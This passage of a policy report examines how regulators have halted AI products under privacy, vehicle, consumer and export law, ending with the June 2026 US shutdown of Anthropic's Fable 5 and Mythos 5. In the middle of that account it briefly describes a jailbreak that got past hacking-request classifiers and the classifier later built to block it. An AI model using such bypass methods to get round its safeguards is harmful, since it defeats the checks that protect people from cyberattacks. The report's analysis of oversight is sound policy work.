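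LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, took it offline immediately after the Stanford findings and published a cleaned version eight months later, in August 2024. At about the same time, Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, but another account there posted a copy. Thousands of models derived from version 1.5 also remained available on other sites, and people who had installed version 1.5 could keep using it offline. Stability AI, which funded the original, had already filtered explicit images out of the training data for version 2, but many users stayed with 1.5 because it would still produce them.

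The takedown was therefore an incomplete withdrawal. A hosting site can automatically block exact copies of a banned file, but a small amount of further training changes the file so that it no longer matches. Removal still has some value, because it makes the model harder to find for people who would not search for long. Companies that built on the model also learn from the removal that something is wrong with it.

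Regulators can also act against firms that run the model for others. An app that generates pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a hosted service wherever its weights came from, so an order can stop it. Similarly, the rule against renting out recalled cars binds rental companies but not private owners. For people who run the model only for themselves, the remaining tools are public warnings and laws against particular uses. Making or possessing sexual images of children is already a crime in many countries, whichever program produced them.

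Orders against hosts would stop much more of the use of a very large model than of a small one. Stable Diffusion 1.5 fits on an ordinary gaming computer, so many people have it at home. A model with a trillion learned numbers, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about 30 times the memory of the best gaming graphics card. Most people who use a model that size do so through a company that rents out the hardware, so a regulator could stop much of the use by ordering a limited number of firms to stop hosting it. Such orders would not affect a criminal group or foreign government with its own servers, and engineers keep finding ways to fit models into less memory.

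Because few measures work once an open model has been released, Leicht and Phillips-Robins want the government to test open models before release, on the assumption that users will strip out the safeguards. They acknowledge that this may make the standard for releasing a capable open model prohibitively high.

### The model as a faulty ingredient

A foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other firms build products, resembles a part or ingredient that one supplier sells to many manufacturers. Takata's airbag inflators are the best-known faulty part, but a contaminated ingredient can affect an even wider range of products. In 2009, salmonella in products from Peanut Corporation of America led more than 200 companies to recall over 3,900 foods, from crackers to ice cream.

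Food regulators can trace an ingredient because American food companies must record who supplied it and which business received it next. No general law requires AI companies to keep similar records. A model's provider knows which accounts pay for its API, but one of those accounts may belong to a reseller with hundreds of customers. A clinic that buys an AI assistant through a reseller may know only the seller's name.

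A hosted model is far easier to repair than peanut paste, because the supplier can correct the fault for all its customers at once. Carmakers had to replace Takata's inflators one car at a time. But a bad update to a hosted model also reaches every customer at once. A peanut company's customers can test each delivery before they use it, while a provider may change a hosted model overnight. Firms can reduce that risk if the provider lets them stay on a fixed version, but they then miss safety repairs until they move to a newer one.

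Whether a model is faulty may depend on the product that uses it. Salmonella is dangerous in both crackers and ice cream, but a model that is unreliable about drug doses does little harm in a program that writes video game dialogue. For that fault, an order against the medical products would protect patients without stopping the games. But a model that gives usable help with building a biological weapon is dangerous in any product that passes users' questions to it, so the order has to go to the supplier and everyone else who hosts the model.

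## Which AI systems have governments already stopped under existing law?

Governments have stopped several AI systems since 2023 under laws not written for AI, including privacy, vehicle and obscenity laws. Each product did something those laws already covered, such as storing personal data or driving on a public road. Officials rarely had to show that the AI model itself was defective.

### Privacy orders against Replika and ChatGPT

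The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, lets a national authority ban a company from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. A chatbot has to process whatever its users type, so a ban effectively shuts it down in that country. In Italy, the president of the data protection authority, the Garante, can issue an urgent order alone, but it lapses unless the full board ratifies it at a meeting held within 30 days.

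On 2 February 2023 the Garante used this power against Replika, a companion chatbot that users can set up as a friend, romantic partner or mentor. Journalists had tested it and reported replies unsuitable for children. According to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), the authority itself established that Replika asked new users only for a name, email address and gender, and did not block people who said they were minors. It did not have to prove that the chatbot had harmed anyone.

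Luka, the American company behind Replika, cut off access from Italy to the app and the website. On 22 June, after 140 days and two requests from Luka, the Garante suspended the ban, subject to six conditions. They included an age check on every registration page and a waiting period, so that a child turned away by the check could not immediately try a different date of birth. Luka had also stopped offering sexual conversations to people who joined after 1 February. In April 2025 the Garante fined Luka €5 million, and a court challenge was pending, according to a note on its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025).

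The ChatGPT order came eight weeks after the one against Replika. On 20 March 2023 a fault let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later the Garante ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. Besides the breach, it objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data, told people too little about this use and did not check users' ages. The Decoder (2023) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government. OpenAI blocked users in Italy and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

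OpenAI and the Garante met by video on 5 April. Six days later, the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions, seven of which OpenAI had to meet before the ban would be lifted. OpenAI had to explain how it used people's data for training, let them object, and let them correct false statements about themselves or, if that was technically impossible, have the data erased. It also had to ask every user in Italy for their age. The other two conditions were a plan for stricter age verification by 31 May and an information campaign in the Italian media by 15 May. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, 29 days after the Garante ordered the ban.

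The Garante later concluded that OpenAI had not run the campaign. By then ChatGPT was back online, so the authority could no longer keep it offline until OpenAI completed the remaining steps. In December 2024 the Garante announced a €15 million fine, mainly for using personal data in training without an adequate legal basis and for telling people too little, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

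The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company based in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for what it does across the EU. Ireland's regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge held that the Garante should have sent the unfinished case to Ireland's regulator, as other national regulators had done.

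The ruling did not concern the 2023 ban. The Garante issued that ban when OpenAI had no recognized European base, so any national regulator could act. Today it would have to leave ChatGPT to the Irish regulator or use the GDPR's urgency procedure, which limits a national measure to three months.

The ban changed ChatGPT more than the fine did. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) credits the ban with the privacy notice, training opt-out and age check that OpenAI added within weeks. But the age check relied on the age users typed in, and OpenAI did not have to change what the model would answer.

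The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Italians also made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model, stayed available in Italy during the ban.

### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

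On 28 January 2025 the Garante sent questions to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer whose chatbot had just become popular worldwide. DeepSeek replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, had removed its app from the Italian app stores and was not subject to the GDPR. The authority found the reply completely inadequate, according to the Garante's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). On 30 January it banned DeepSeek from processing the data of people in Italy. Its reasons included a privacy policy available only in English, the storage of users' data in China and the lack of a representative in the EU.

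The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) reports that on the day of the order, the DeepSeek app was no longer in Apple's and Google's stores, but the website still worked and people with accounts could still log in. Defying the order carries fines and a criminal penalty, which are hard to impose on a company in Hangzhou that denies the law applies to it. The ban was still in force in March 2026, and the Cross-Border Data Forum considers DeepSeek effectively excluded from the Italian market.

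South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, reached a similar result by agreement. It began reviewing DeepSeek in January 2025 and found that the company disclosed too little about sharing data with third parties and might be collecting too much. On 15 February, DeepSeek's apps were removed from South Korean app stores. The commission described this as a voluntary suspension, apparently DeepSeek's first in any country, according to The Korea Times (2025).

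South Korea's pause on DeepSeek's app applied only to new downloads. According to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025), about 1.2 million people in the country had used the app on their phones in the fourth week of January, and they could keep using it. An official advised them to delete it or avoid entering personal information. In product-safety terms, this was a withdrawal with a public warning, but not a recall.

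In April the commission recommended that DeepSeek find a legal basis for sending data abroad and delete the prompts it had already transferred (Korea JoongAng Daily, *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*, 2025). If DeepSeek accepted the recommendation within ten days, it would have the force of a correction order, and the company would have to report its progress within 60 days (Radio Free Asia, *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas*, 2025). DeepSeek accepted part of it, published a privacy policy in Korean and resumed downloads on 28 April (The Asia Business Daily, *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*), ending a 72-day pause.

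Neither Italy's nor South Korea's action affected DeepSeek's open weights, so people there could still run the model themselves or use a copy hosted by another company. That gap mattered little for privacy, because a copy on someone's own computer sends nothing to China, but it would matter much more if officials were worried about what the model could help people do.

### Cruise's driverless permits

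California requires companies to hold a permit before they test or operate driverless cars on public roads. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can suspend a permit immediately if the cars pose an unreasonable risk to the public. It can also suspend one if the company misrepresents information about their safety. In October 2023 it suspended the permits of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, on both grounds.

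On the night of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but also hit her. The robotaxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and made the car pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said Cruise showed it video only up to the car's first stop, and that it learned about the dragging from another agency. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended the permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. Cruise insisted it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired later found that staff had tried to play it over a poor internet connection but had not mentioned the dragging aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging.

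The missing information made the suspension much easier to justify, because the DMV did not need a crash rate to conclude that it could not rely on what Cruise told it. A single crash that a human driver had started would have been weak evidence against a whole fleet. In its later recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a driver.

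The order still allowed Cruise to test cars with a safety driver. Two days later the company stopped its driverless service everywhere, including outside California, and on 7 November it recalled the software in all 950 cars. Cruise updated the software quickly but never got its driverless permits back. In 2024 it paid $1.5 million to NHTSA over incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

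### The blocks on Grok

In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to turn photographs of real women and children into sexualized images. On 3 January, X said that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Under this policy, X would punish users afterwards, but Grok could still make the images.

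On 10 January, Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. The communications ministry relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to make sure they do not contain or spread prohibited material, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok*. Malaysia followed a day later under its 1998 communications law. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission had sent notices on 3 and 8 January demanding technical controls, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok*. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report images, and the regulator complained that they "failed to address the inherent risks" of the tool's design, according to Bernama, the Malaysian news agency. The Philippines announced a ban on 15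 January and treated the images as a cybercrime, according to RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school.

Britain did not block Grok, but its online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). By 15 January X said it had taken steps to stop the Grok account on X from creating intimate images of people. Ofcom welcomed the change and continued investigating. Several governments were putting pressure on X at once, so the change cannot be credited to the blocks alone.

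Malaysia restored access to Grok on 23 January, after 12 days. Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reported that officials had met X's representatives two days earlier, and that the company then confirmed it had put the required safeguards in place. The Sun Malaysia's *Malaysia lifts suspension on Musk's Grok chatbot* (2026) reported that MCMC had also appointed solicitors to start legal proceedings. The Philippines lifted its ban at about the same time, according to ContentAsia.

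Indonesia kept its block on Grok longer. On 27 January it was still waiting for confirmation that Grok met its requirements, according to Bernama's *Indonesia Maintains Block On AI Chatbot Grok Pending Compliance* (2026). It let the service resume on 1 February, about three weeks after the block, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). By then X had sent the ministry a written commitment listing its safeguards. The ministry said Grok's return was conditional and that it could review the return at any time, according to VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*.

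These assurances were weaker evidence than the inspections that returned each grounded 737-9 to service. Officials could have checked the safeguards themselves by asking Grok, in several languages and wordings, to alter photographs of consenting adults. Anyone with a virtual private network, which routes traffic through another country, can get around a network block. A block also doesn't remove images already in circulation or stop other programs from making them, including the copies of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on people's own computers.

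### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in almost any industry. It has used this power to make companies delete AI models, which goes further than switching off a service.

Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photographs. The FTC alleged that the company misled users about when it applied face recognition to their pictures, and that it kept the photographs of people who had closed their accounts after promising to delete them. Everalbum used millions of faces from users' photographs to develop face recognition technology, which it sold to other businesses. In a settlement announced in January 2021, it agreed to delete the improperly used photographs, the face data taken from them and any models or algorithms developed with them, and to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement. But it had already closed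 the app in August 2020, and it said that its newest model did not use Ever users' data.

The case against Rite Aid was about harm to shoppers. From 2012 to 2020 the pharmacy chain used face recognition in hundreds of stores to spot suspected shoplifters, and staff followed, searched or publicly accused people whom the system had wrongly matched. One stored image set off more than 900 alerts in five days across more than 130 stores. In December 2023 Rite Aid, which had already turned the system off, agreed not to use face recognition for security for five years. It also had to delete the images it had collected and the algorithms built from them, and tell outside companies that had received them to do the same.

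Both orders therefore came after the product had stopped, and mainly prevented the companies from benefiting from the data later. Deletion is also hard to verify, because a copied file looks the same as the original and an inspector cannot search every disk. Preventing training is easier. In August 2024 Ireland's privacy regulator asked the High Court to stop X from training Grok on European users' public posts, and within weeks X agreed to stop permanently, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

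FTC orders normally last 20 years, but a later commission can reopen them. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the FTC to review past orders that might unduly burden AI innovation. That December the commission set aside a 2024 order that had barred Rytr, an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. That order did not require Rytr to delete a model, but the reversal shows that an order may not survive a change in policy. Rite Aid's order now has little effect because the chain closed its last stores in October 2025. Everalbum and Rite Aid both accepted deletion in settlements, so neither case tested whether the FTC could force deletion on a company that contested it.

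### Chinese removal campaigns

China removes AI products in bulk. In August 2023, two weeks before new rules on generative AI took effect, Apple took more than 100 ChatGPT-style apps off its Chinese store. In April 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, announced a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. Its targets included chatbots without official registration, apps that "undress" people in photographs, and tools that clone voices or swap faces without consent.

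In June the regulator reported that the first phase had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps, agents and mini-programs (which run inside larger apps such as WeChat). Platforms had also removed more than 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content and acted against about 3,700 accounts. The campaign relied partly on China's generative AI rules, which require registration, and partly on the regulator's general authority over online platforms.

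No Western regulator has reported removals on that scale, but the figures are hard to interpret. They count an app with millions of users the same as a mini-program that hardly anyone opened. They do not show how many products returned under another name, or whether people who had already installed an app could still use it. They are closer to the CPSC's count of takedown notices than to a recall completion rate.

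### Fast laws and the harms they miss

| System and place | Law | From concern to action | What stopped | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | Privacy | 10 days after the breach | Access from Italy | Restored after 29 days |
| DeepSeek, Italy | Privacy | 2 days after the first questions | App downloads; website still open on the day of the order | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | Privacy | A few weeks after the review began | New downloads | Resumed after 72 days |
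| Cruise, California | Vehicle permits | 22 days after the crash | Driverless cars | Permits never restored |
| Grok, Malaysia | Communications | 8 days after the first notice | Access from Malaysia | Restored after 12 days |
| Rite Aid, United States | Consumer protection | Years | Future use of face recognition | Five-year ban |

The quickest orders came under laws that let officials act before finishing an investigation, on grounds they could check from outside the company. The Garante could read a privacy policy in an afternoon, much as an EPA inspector can see that a weedkiller's label is wrong. Officials did not need access to the model's weights or an explanation of how it produced its answers.

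Legal requirements that are easy to check can also be easy to meet without reducing the danger. OpenAI was able to get ChatGPT back online in Italy by adding notices, forms and an age question. A chatbot that sometimes gave dangerous medical advice could have met the same conditions and gone on giving it. The GDPR requires accuracy only for information about identifiable people. The FTC could act if the company had made false claims about the chatbot's safety or if the agency could prove substantial injury, but that would take much longer than checking a privacy notice.

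Cooperation depended on what the company stood to lose. OpenAI wanted Italian customers, and X wanted access to Indonesia, one of the world's most populous countries. DeepSeek told the Garante that it had no plans to enter the Italian market, so the threat of exclusion had less force. Orders also apply only within the jurisdiction that issues them. After California's order, Cruise chose to close its service across the United States.

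None of these laws covers a model whose main danger is that it could help someone break into computer networks or make a weapon. Such a model may handle personal data lawfully, refuse to make sexual images and come from a company that has been truthful with its customers. When the US government wanted to stop two frontier models in June 2026 because of what they could do, it used export controls, which were designed mainly for goods and technology leaving the country.

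## What happened when the United States forced two AI models offline in June 2026?

The two models were Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic released on 9 June 2026. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to trusted organizations in its Project Glasswing, which use it to find and repair software flaws. It offered Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful hacking help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to refuse many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. Anthropic warned at launch that it probably could not make any model immune to every jailbreak.

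### From release to shutdown

Officials already distrusted Anthropic's control over who could use Mythos. The company had released an earlier version to a small group in April, and the administration later approved a list of 111 further organizations. Anthropic then told officials it had added about 50 more. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), one of these was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. *They screwed us* (Axios, 2026) reports that the administration first threatened export controls over a case of this kind, and that a source close to Anthropic said the company had cut off the telecom firm without needing the threat.

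On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy had mentioned the problem on a White House call about something else, and officials had urged him to take it to Bessent. He added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' frontier models too.

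*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) gives differing accounts of the next day. An official said the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat.

At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). "Foreign person" covered anyone who was neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if Anthropic did not comply.

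Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's other models kept running.

The order's terms still allowed Americans to use Fable 5, but Anthropic could comply only by taking both models off the market, as officials had asked that afternoon. Lutnick therefore did not have to order the withdrawal directly. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected to "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over a narrow potential jailbreak.

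### What the Amazon researchers found

The government's supporters described the jailbreak as a grave flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI official, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to repair or withdraw the model. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the more powerful model's full hacking abilities.

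Anthropic described a much smaller problem. On the day of the order, it said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and that the model had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It later added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models. Three less capable models (its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7) could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight weaker models that it named could reproduce the exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had ever refused to fix the problem.

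Those tests are good evidence that the behavior in the Amazon report did not depend on Fable 5's special abilities. But the government's claim was about how far the same bypass could have gone against harder targets, which the tests don't show. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the report after Anthropic shared it, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line". She said the researchers had asked the questions a normal defender would ask.

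Commerce published no tests of its own with the order. S&P Global (2026) reported that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for the analysis. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old safeguards and the new ones and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers thought well of the safeguards that its secretary had treated as inadequate. Anthropic's account is better supported than the department's, though partly because only Anthropic has published results.

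The Amazon report may have been only one reason for the order. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* connected the order to suspicions that a Chinese organization had used Mythos. That would explain why the order covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak.

### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday 15 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday, according to Herrera and Nolan. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no developer can build.

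The order cut off some of the people it was presumably meant to protect. Glasswing members had been using Mythos 5 to repair their own software, and Britain's AI Security Institute was still evaluating the models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the order, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5, as well as Anthropic's own foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 stayed under the full restriction, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's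 Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day but still had to re-enable it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

The main technical change was a new classifier trained on the technique in the Amazon report. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. If 1% of attempts got through and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says the few answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure covers only this one technique, which the company already knew about.

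The new classifier also wrongly blocks ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic did not say how much more often, so outsiders can't judge whether the benefit of the repair outweighs this drawback.

According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Lutnick's letter withdrawing the controls rested on Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or if circumstances changed. Anthropic separately said it would give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, quickly share information on serious jailbreaks, devote staff and computing power to joint research, and work toward a voluntary industry-wide security standard.

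Anthropic had begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's own tests, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first measure. Had both sides agreed on such a scale before June, they could at least have judged the jailbreak by the same criteria.

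### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick acted through an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Commerce has used these letters fairly often to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

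The letter to Anthropic cited two legal grounds, one of which was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the U.S. Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, federal agencies jointly identify emerging and foundational technologies essential to national security, and the commerce secretary then controls their export. The secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required".

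That wording allows letters like Lutnick's, but only for technologies that the agencies have identified through a process that must include a public comment period. On 18 June four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the required process for these models (Members of Congress' *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). Kessler later testified that BIS does not need the State, Defense and Energy departments to approve an "is informed" letter, but that does not explain how an AI model came to be an identified technology.

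The letter's other ground was section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when it finds an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military-intelligence agencies in China, Russia, Venezuela and a few other countries. Freifeld of Reuters reported on 15 June that Lutnick had asserted such a risk. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found some factual basis for the risk in the models' reported hacking abilities, but called it "without precedent" to use that ground for a worldwide rule covering every foreign person.

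Both grounds apply only to exports and similar transfers, so the order depends on whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreign user types a question and reads the answer. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who handles the weights probably receives technology in this sense, but an ordinary user receives only the answers.

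Lawyers had several reasons to doubt that answering a prompt is a release. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. BIS also said in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought BIS lacked that power. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

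Commerce would probably point to distillation, in which someone sends a model an enormous number of questions and trains a new model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this to its models. On that argument, a provider that allows enough access gradually hands over the technology. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters that machine-readable object code is exempt from the deemed-export rule even though an expert can, with effort, work back from it to the source code. Because distillation takes so many questions, it would also justify limiting heavy users more readily than barring a Canadian programmer with a single account.

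Rozenshtein, a law professor, raised another possibility, that an answer from Fable 5 might itself be an export if it gave working attack code to a user in Moscow. The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and tools for cyberattacks can be controlled items. But most of what people ask Fable 5 has nothing to do with hacking, and Lutnick restricted the models rather than particular answers. The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless defended the order's breadth as the cautious choice, because officials could stop the possible export first and settle the technical merits later (Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*).

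The order was probably lawful as applied to foreign employees who handled the weights, if the models were properly controlled. To defend it as applied to ordinary users, Commerce would have had to persuade a court to depart from BIS's published position.

No court ruled on the question. Anthropic did not sue over the order. It was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a separate blacklisting and had filed confidentially to go public, so it had good reason to settle quickly. On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, sued instead. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and employed developers in Canada who had lost access. It asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

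Legion argued that the order exceeded the government's powers under several statutes. This approach avoided relying on due process, a weak argument for customers after the nursing home case. Legion's claim of "existential" harm was less convincing, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and Anthropic's older models still worked. Legion dropped the suit after access returned. Its lawyer, Diana Shutzer, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

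### How the order differed from a recall

| | Ordinary mandatory recall in the US | Order of 12 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A defect, a broken rule or a probable serious harm | Risk that military-intelligence users in certain countries would get the models |
| Reasons | The agency normally names the product and hazard in public | Private letter that gave no facts about the risk; the press obtained it |
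| Hearing | Before the order, or within days of it for food and devices | Phone calls that day, then talks; the company could apply for a licence |
| Scope | The faulty product | Both models, for every foreign person; in practice, for everyone |
| Return | A repair, replacement or refund, under a plan the agency can check | "Until further notice", with no stated test |

Export law was a poor fit for the reported problem. Amazon's jailbreak would have worked as well for a criminal in Ohio, whom export law does not cover, as for a Russian intelligence officer. A regulator with a power like the FDA's over medical devices would have had to show a reasonable probability of serious harm. On the public evidence, a few minor flaws that weaker models could also find would not have met that standard, though a bypass that unlocked Mythos 5's full abilities might have.

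Like the FAA's grounding of the 737 MAX, the order rested on incomplete evidence, came without a hearing, and had no end date. But the FAA published its order and its reasons, and airlines could ask an appeals court to review them. Anthropic received the letter about four hours after the 1 p.m. call and said it had been given only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. Even Triangle, the kratom company, got a written notice and a day to respond.

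The two sides had no agreed way to show that the problem was gone. The House members asked what criteria Commerce would use to restore access and who would decide. Lutnick's eventual answer combined a repair officials had tested with promises about future models. Recalled products normally return to sale once they are fixed, and regulators seldom also require promises about a company's future products.

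The order stopped use more effectively than any physical recall in this report. A few hours after the letter, nobody outside Anthropic could use either model. Customers could switch to Opus 4.8, so the shutdown caused nothing like the formula shortage after Abbott closed its plant. But if Anthropic's tests were right, people could still get from a competitor's model what the Amazon researchers had got from Fable 5.

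### Voluntary review or licensing?

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models. According to the text in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model qualifies, give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed 90 days and that some industry officials pushed for 14.

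Section 3(c) of the executive order states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The disclaimer covers only section 3, and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers, so Lutnick could send the letter without breaching the order's text.

The same order gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. They reportedly finished the framework in early August, but the administration declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

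OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June, before the framework existed, but only to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. It said it had limited the launch at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. Nobody had ordered OpenAI to wait, but the company had seen the government act against Anthropic two weeks before the limited launch.

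The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result licensing without a statute. It warns that a president could use secret standards to favor friendly companies, and notes that the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for months. Remarks from the administration support the licensing part of this argument. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the government first. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's path.

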